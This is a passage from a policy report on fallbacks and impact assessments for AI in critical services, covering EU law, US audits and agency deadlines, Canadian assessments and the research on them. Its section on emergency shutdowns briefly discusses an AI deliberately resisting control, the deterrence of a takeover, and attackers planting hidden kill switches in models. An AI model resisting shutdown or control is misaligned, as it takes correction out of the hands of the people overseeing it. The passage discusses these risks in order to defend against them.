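In the EU, suppliers are partly responsible for resilience. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lives. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. Suppliers may achieve this through technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after its launch, they must also limit the risk that it learns from its own biased outputs.

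Unlike aviation's rules, the article doesn't set a maximum failure rate for each category of harm, and it lets suppliers decide whether to use redundancy. This flexibility is reasonable, because the same Act covers exam marking and gas networks, and nobody could show a one-in-a-billion failure rate for either. But until technical standards specify the details, two suppliers of similar systems can both comply while providing very different levels of protection.

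The duty also covers only the system itself. A supplier that provided two servers in separate data centres and a warning when both fail would have a strong case that its product was robust, but it can't keep nurses in practice or an operator at the waterworks. Other parts of the Act require suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, which according to Sharma and Pursiainen can include built-in limits that the AI can't override. The customer would still have to arrange for people to take over.

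### Emergency shutdowns

Turning off a dangerous AI system is possible only if the services that depend on it can survive without it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) applies this to the most extreme cases, in which AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly. Stopping the AI might mean shutting down data centres, communications networks or even the power supply. Leaders are more likely to order such a shutdown if they know people will still have food, medicine and electricity for essential uses.

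As a rough example, suppose officials believe there is a 10% chance that a fault in a widely used medical AI will kill 1,000 people unless they switch it off today. Waiting would cause 100 deaths on average. If hospitals can't cope without the AI and the shutdown would cause 300 deaths, officials have a reason to wait, even though the danger is real. If hospitals have practised working without it and the shutdown would cause 20 deaths, officials should switch it off.

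Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents that develop too fast for people to stop, such as AI systems that drive each other to use up a shared resource. They would work like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply, or the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. Because they need nobody's permission, he doesn't think they depend on leaders' confidence in the same way. But somebody has to set the threshold at which they trip, and an operator whose service can't survive a false alarm will be tempted to set it so high that the breaker acts too late.

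If an AI system were deliberately resisting control, officials would have to choose among increasingly drastic measures and keep them in place until they had removed the threat. Gruetzemacher also suggests that credible plans could deter such a system from trying to take control. This is speculative, and he acknowledges that the framework needs much more work before anyone could use it. There is still a case for preparing essential services to run without AI, because those preparations also help in an ordinary outage.

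### Costs and new faults

Protecting against an AI failure can cost as much as the AI saves. Covering one post at the waterworks day and night takes about five full-time staff. If the company bought the dosing model to cut that post, keeping the post as a fallback would cancel most of the saving. It might be cheaper to train people who already work on site and have each of them set the dose by hand for one shift a month. If the company finds even this too expensive, then the model was saving it money only because the town was carrying the risk.

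Safeguards can also fail, as Workday's disaster-recovery systems did. A faulty sensor might close the automatic valve twice a year. If an operator is on site, the water is flowing again within an hour. If the valve closes at night with nobody there and the next shift ten hours away, the eight-hour tank runs dry and the town loses its water. The company could use two sensors and close the valve only if both read too high, but then one stuck sensor could let a real overdose through.

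Warnings have a similar drawback. Sharma and Pursiainen caution that a continuous stream of alerts from AI can overwhelm the people supervising it, especially when time is short. The FAA expects aircraft makers to assess false alerts as well as missed ones, and to treat the loss of a warning as a failure in itself. It also recognises that frequent tests of a hidden part can do harm if they require complicated work beside the runway, because mechanics are then more likely to make a mistake. Testing the part less often in a proper workshop may be safer.

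An attacker can also use an emergency stop. Sharma and Pursiainen describe models in which an adversary has hidden a "kill switch" that does nothing until somebody triggers it. A legitimate remote shutdown can be just as dangerous if an attacker gains control of it, so the organisation has to control who can use it and make sure it still works when the network is down.

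## Do impact assessments change what gets protected?

An impact assessment protects people only if someone acts on it, for example by training an operator or leaving a model switched off. The fullest records of what officials do after assessing AI come from the US and Canadian governments. They show that agencies list their AI systems and occasionally withdraw one, but they contain almost nothing about fallbacks.

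### An audit of 17 sector assessments

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the nine federal agencies responsible for critical infrastructure to assess the risks of AI in their sectors within 90 days. They submitted 17 assessments, one for each of 16 sectors and one for elections. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checked them against six basic steps of a risk assessment.

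| Step | Assessments that did it fully | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the method | 15 | 2 did it partly |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | None |
| Identify the risks, including their likelihood | 0 | 16 did it partly, 1 not at all |
| Measure the level of risk | 0 | All 17 fell short |
| List mitigations | 16 | 1 did not |
| Match mitigations to risks | 0 | 7 did it partly, 10 not at all |

The agencies listed more than 150 beneficial uses of AI. One assessment's mitigations included redundant systems, fail-safes and kill switches, but another mentioned multiple strategies for keeping networks reliable without saying what they were. A water company couldn't tell from lists like these whether to buy a second chlorine sensor or keep an operator on site at night.

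GAO attributes the poor matching partly to the missing risk levels. Only one assessment estimated how likely any of its risks was. This is understandable because there was little data, but assessors can match a measure to a failure without knowing its probability. For example, if they know that a dosing model can fail, they can list manual dosing as the measure for that failure.

The agencies blamed the 90-day limit, and most said that AI was changing too fast and that they had too little data on its uses and risks. GAO found another cause in the Department of Homeland Security template that most of them had followed. The template left out likelihood, the level of risk and the matching of mitigations to risks, and the agencies mostly left out the same things. This is some of the best evidence that officials answer the questions on a form and little else. It also suggests a simple remedy,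 adding the missing questions to the template, although agencies with only 90 days might have answered them badly.

### After the order was revoked

Homeland Security issued a better template in August 2024. It covered matching mitigations to risks but still didn't fully cover the likelihood of those risks. GAO recommended fixing the remaining gaps quickly, and the department agreed and promised new guidance by 31 March 2025.

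The second round of assessments was due in January 2025. President Trump took office that month and rescinded the order behind them. According to the website PolicyRisk, M-25-21 has superseded the order's framework. GAO still lists its recommendation as open. In February 2026 the department estimated that it would finish by 31 March 2027, two years later than it had promised. It explained that the government had paused a separate memorandum on infrastructure security while reviewing its policy.

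GAO's update doesn't mention whether any agency filed a second assessment. GAO also withheld the sector each finding concerned because the material could be sensitive, so a water company can't find out how well the government assessed its sector in the first round.

### The April 2026 deadline

The threat in M-25-21 was stronger, because federal agencies had to apply the required practices to their high-impact AI by 3 April 2026 or stop using it. The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and checked their published lists of AI uses. These are some of the results from its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

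| Agency | What it reported or published | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Compliance details for 90 deployed uses; four others moved back to pre-deployment or retired | Four systems left service |
| Labor | Paused or discontinued any use that fell short | Some systems left service, number not given |
| NASA | Removed uses that fell short; its one high-impact use still lacked an independent review | Some systems left service, number not given |
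| State | Retired one use that had been in a pilot; gave no details of an appeal process for two others | One pilot ended |
| Energy | Reclassified two deployed uses as not high-impact | The duty no longer applies |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system; its one deployed high-impact use didn't yet meet every requirement | The duty no longer applies to the records system |
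| Transportation, Commerce, Health, Justice, Homeland Security | No updated list | Unknown |

The withdrawals are the best evidence of real change because staff stopped using the systems, but they are hard to interpret. If the four Veterans Affairs systems were in addition to the 90, the department withdrew about one in 24, and some of those may have been due for retirement anyway. The deadline also covered testing, monitoring, training and appeals, so the withdrawals can't be attributed to impact assessments alone. A withdrawal makes people safer only if the system was doing harm or staff can manage without it.

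The completed entries for the other 90 uses are weaker evidence. These uses include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. An entry can show that a fail-safe exists, but not how well doctors manage without the tool.

Reclassifying a system may be correct. The Energy Department's two reclassified uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot at a national laboratory, and an office assistant seems unlikely to be the principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights or safety. But reclassification also lets an agency meet a deadline without changing the system, so a drop in the number of high-impact uses doesn't show that the government's AI has become safer.

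The number of high-impact uses reported also depends on how carefully an agency looks. The Small Business Administration reported none, but five months later its inspector general concluded that it needed better classifications for high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The government's personnel office has advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably doesn't count as high-impact, as FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports.

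Homeland Security had been in a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days when FedScoop published its findings. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, rejected this as an excuse because agencies had known about the deadline for a year. An internal review in 2024 had already found several incomplete privacy reviews at the department, some for generative AI tools, according to Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*.

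Safeguards can also disappear after an agency has written them down. In October 2026, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). This is one official's view of one department, but most assessments rely on human oversight as a safeguard, and an assessment written before the cuts would still list it.

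### Canada's published assessments

Canada's departments must publish their assessments, but few were available at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one, which came from the Treasury Board, the body that made the rule. Staff at the board's secretariat later counted five (Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*). They noted that the rule covered only systems developed or bought since April 2020, that the pandemic had diverted staff, and that some departments might not have known about the rule. The secretariat had not disciplined anyone. The Conversation's *The federal government’s proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* later counted 18.

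In November 2025 the government published a register of 409 AI systems. That is some 390 more than the number of assessments, but the counts come from different years and many of the systems only search, translate or summarise documents, so the difference doesn't show how many assessments are missing. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses every entry. The systems belong to 42 of the more than 200 organisations in the federal government. Entries rarely describe how departments train staff to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures, and many don't mention uncertainty.

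The register is more useful for finding suppliers that provide many systems. Das and colleagues count 46 systems from Microsoft, about 11% of the total. An official reading the whole register could ask what would happen if all 46 stopped on the same day.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) examines the impact assessment for a system that sorts applications for Canadian visitor visas. The system groups applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. Officers make all final decisions, including every refusal. The immigration department rated the system Level II, or "moderate", and said it would have "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms. Only nine of the assessment's 65 questions about risk invited a long answer.

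The researchers compared this with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on immigration. About 5% of the posts clearly concerned visitor visas. One applicant saw the official processing time rise from about 210 days to more than 390. Another was pregnant and wanted her parents with her for the birth in November, but feared another refusal. Das and colleagues argue that the department's ratings don't match the experience of waiting for people like them.

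Reddit users aren't a representative sample, and the posts don't show that the sorting system caused the delays. It may well have shortened some. But if the system failed, longer waits would be the most obvious harm, and an assessment that gives little weight to waiting would understate that harm.

*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) makes a related criticism of another Canadian assessment, for a tool that reads employee reviews, because it includes little discussion of why the tool might produce bad results. Without those causes, an engineer could not fill in the lower half of a fault tree.

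### Trials of assessment templates

In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) also tested whether filling in a template changes what people think. They ran an 80-minute exercise with 38 students on a university course about AI and society. In teams of three or four, the students played a scientist, a product manager and a user representative at a company with a realistic video chatbot. Half of the teams assessed a general-purpose version and half assessed a version for job interviews. Each team used one of three templates, from Canada's Treasury Board, Microsoft or the US government's council of chief information officers.

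Afterwards, half the students chose a different value, such as safety or fairness, as the most urgent for their product. The students' average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, and 15 of the 19 who changed their rating became more concerned. They also gave machine learning experts more of the responsibility for dealing with harm, with the average rating rising from 4.24 to 4.50.

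The students' new worries often came from the template they had used. Five students who had used Microsoft's template named stereotyping as a top concern, and nobody else did. Several who had used the US template worried about children. Each template had prompted its users to consider that subject. A question about who would do the work during an outage might have the same effect, but the results don't show whether it would.

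Johnson and Heidari call their evidence preliminary and did no significance tests. Every team had a template, so some of the students who changed their minds might have done so after 80 minutes of discussion without one. The exercise also measured opinions, and no student had to spend money on a safeguard or delay a launch.

Some of the students' complaints apply to real departments. One student noticed that Canada's questions about mitigation cover whether a procedure exists but not what it consists of. Another wanted to see which alternative answers would lower the risk score. A department one point away from lighter duties has a stronger motive than a student to look for those answers.

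People who used a template for longer reported similar difficulties. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work* (2024) describes a one-week trial with 15 research interns. Many found the template helpful for judging how serious a harm was and planning what to do about it, but some wanted more help with likelihood and magnitude, and four disagreed that its length was suitable. The largest study of assessments in use is *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, for which Ashar, Ginena and colleagues carried out 107 assessments with staff at a large online company. They studied the difficulties of the people doing the assessments, not whether the company's systems became safer.

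### The main criticisms and the replies

The people who fill in an assessment usually want the system to go ahead. Outside review is the obvious remedy, and Canada requires it for all but the lowest-impact systems. According to guidance from the Government of Canada (2025), reviewers check the technical soundness and ethics of the assessment and its supporting documents. For the visa system, reviewers from the National Research Council praised the simple model and suggested experimenting with more complex ones. The review didn't change the system, but the immigration department had to defend its choice of the simple model, which it kept because it was easier to explain.

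A review works only if it happens in time and others can see the result. Bitar and colleagues found that Canada's rule didn't specify when reviews had to happen or require departments to publish anything about them. They proposed completing each review before launch and publishing a plain-language summary. In the US, NASA's review was unfinished at the deadline, and the Department of Energy had waived the review of a document search tool.

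Agencies can't safely publish everything, since a detailed account of how a waterworks could fail would also help an attacker. But security isn't always the reason for secrecy. The US Department of Labor keeps its impact assessment forms in a "secure repository", according to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025), although the only high-impact use it now lists is a tool that removes personal details from text. An agency could publish its fallback and when staff last tested it without revealing how to break the system.

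Timing is harder to fix. An early assessment can still change the design, but several of Johnson and Heidari's students said they knew too little about the product to answer its questions. Assessors have better information later, but by then the organisation has spent its money and promised a launch date. Johnson and Heidari propose repeating the assessment as the system develops.

Organisations should also reassess after an incident, even a minor one. Waymo, for example, had trouble with its hotline in June 2025, six months before the blackout. It could have worked out then how the hotline would handle hundreds of stalled cars.

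Critics also object that assessors leave out the people a system affects. This weakens an assessment of resilience, because those people often know what happens when a service stops. A benefit claimant can explain what ten weeks without payment would mean, and a night nurse knows whether anyone still screens for sepsis by hand. Involving them costs money, so CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) calls for funding for public participation in the EU's fundamental rights assessments. It also calls for the authorities to review assessments in advance and for ways to challenge the results.

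Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, describe an attempt to involve residents in assessing a computer vision pilot in San José, California. A front-page newspaper article broke the news of the pilot while the assessment was still under way. Young and Kneese ask who pays for such work and how an organisation responds to the evidence. The second question matters more here, because a city can carry on as planned even after residents identify a serious problem.

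Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) raise a deeper objection in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*. They argue that people and institutions decide what counts as an impact, and that their choice can differ from the harm others suffer. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of a face recognition company that limits the difference in accuracy between groups to 10%. That difference is easy to measure, but it doesn't include the distress or lost income of someone the system keeps misidentifying.

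Continuity planners are also tempted to rely on hours of downtime, because software records those automatically but not how many patients went unscreened in that time. Measuring downtime is still better than measuring nothing, as long as the hospital occasionally checks it against what happened to patients.

Most of these critics want better assessments, not fewer. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021) breaks the process into ten components, including harms and redress, and explores how each can fail. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* draws on work with England's health service to trial assessments, and defends them as a useful step from principles to practice. Even a poor assessment can be useful if it is published, because others can then dispute it. The visa study could compare the immigration department's ratings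 with applicants' accounts only because the department had published those ratings.

### Whether assessed systems fail with less harm

No study has yet measured whether AI systems that went through an impact assessment do less harm when they fail. Comparing assessed systems with others wouldn't answer the question, because governments demand the most thorough assessments for the systems that can do the most damage. Assessed systems might therefore do more harm when they fail, even if every assessment had helped.

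A fairer test would choose at random which hospitals get help with an assessment. Suppose 200 hospitals use the same sepsis alert, and researchers help half of them assess what would happen if it stopped. Each hospital has a serious outage once in five years. Staff fail to screen patients by hand in 50% of outages without an assessment and in 30% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 93 outages in each group. At 20 outages a year per group, that would take more than four and a half years, and half the hospitals would go without help the whole time.

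Planned exercises would be much faster. If every hospital switched the alert off for one shift, the researchers would have 100 results from each group within weeks. They would learn whether nurses had kept screening patients, but they would still need real outages to find out whether fewer patients died.
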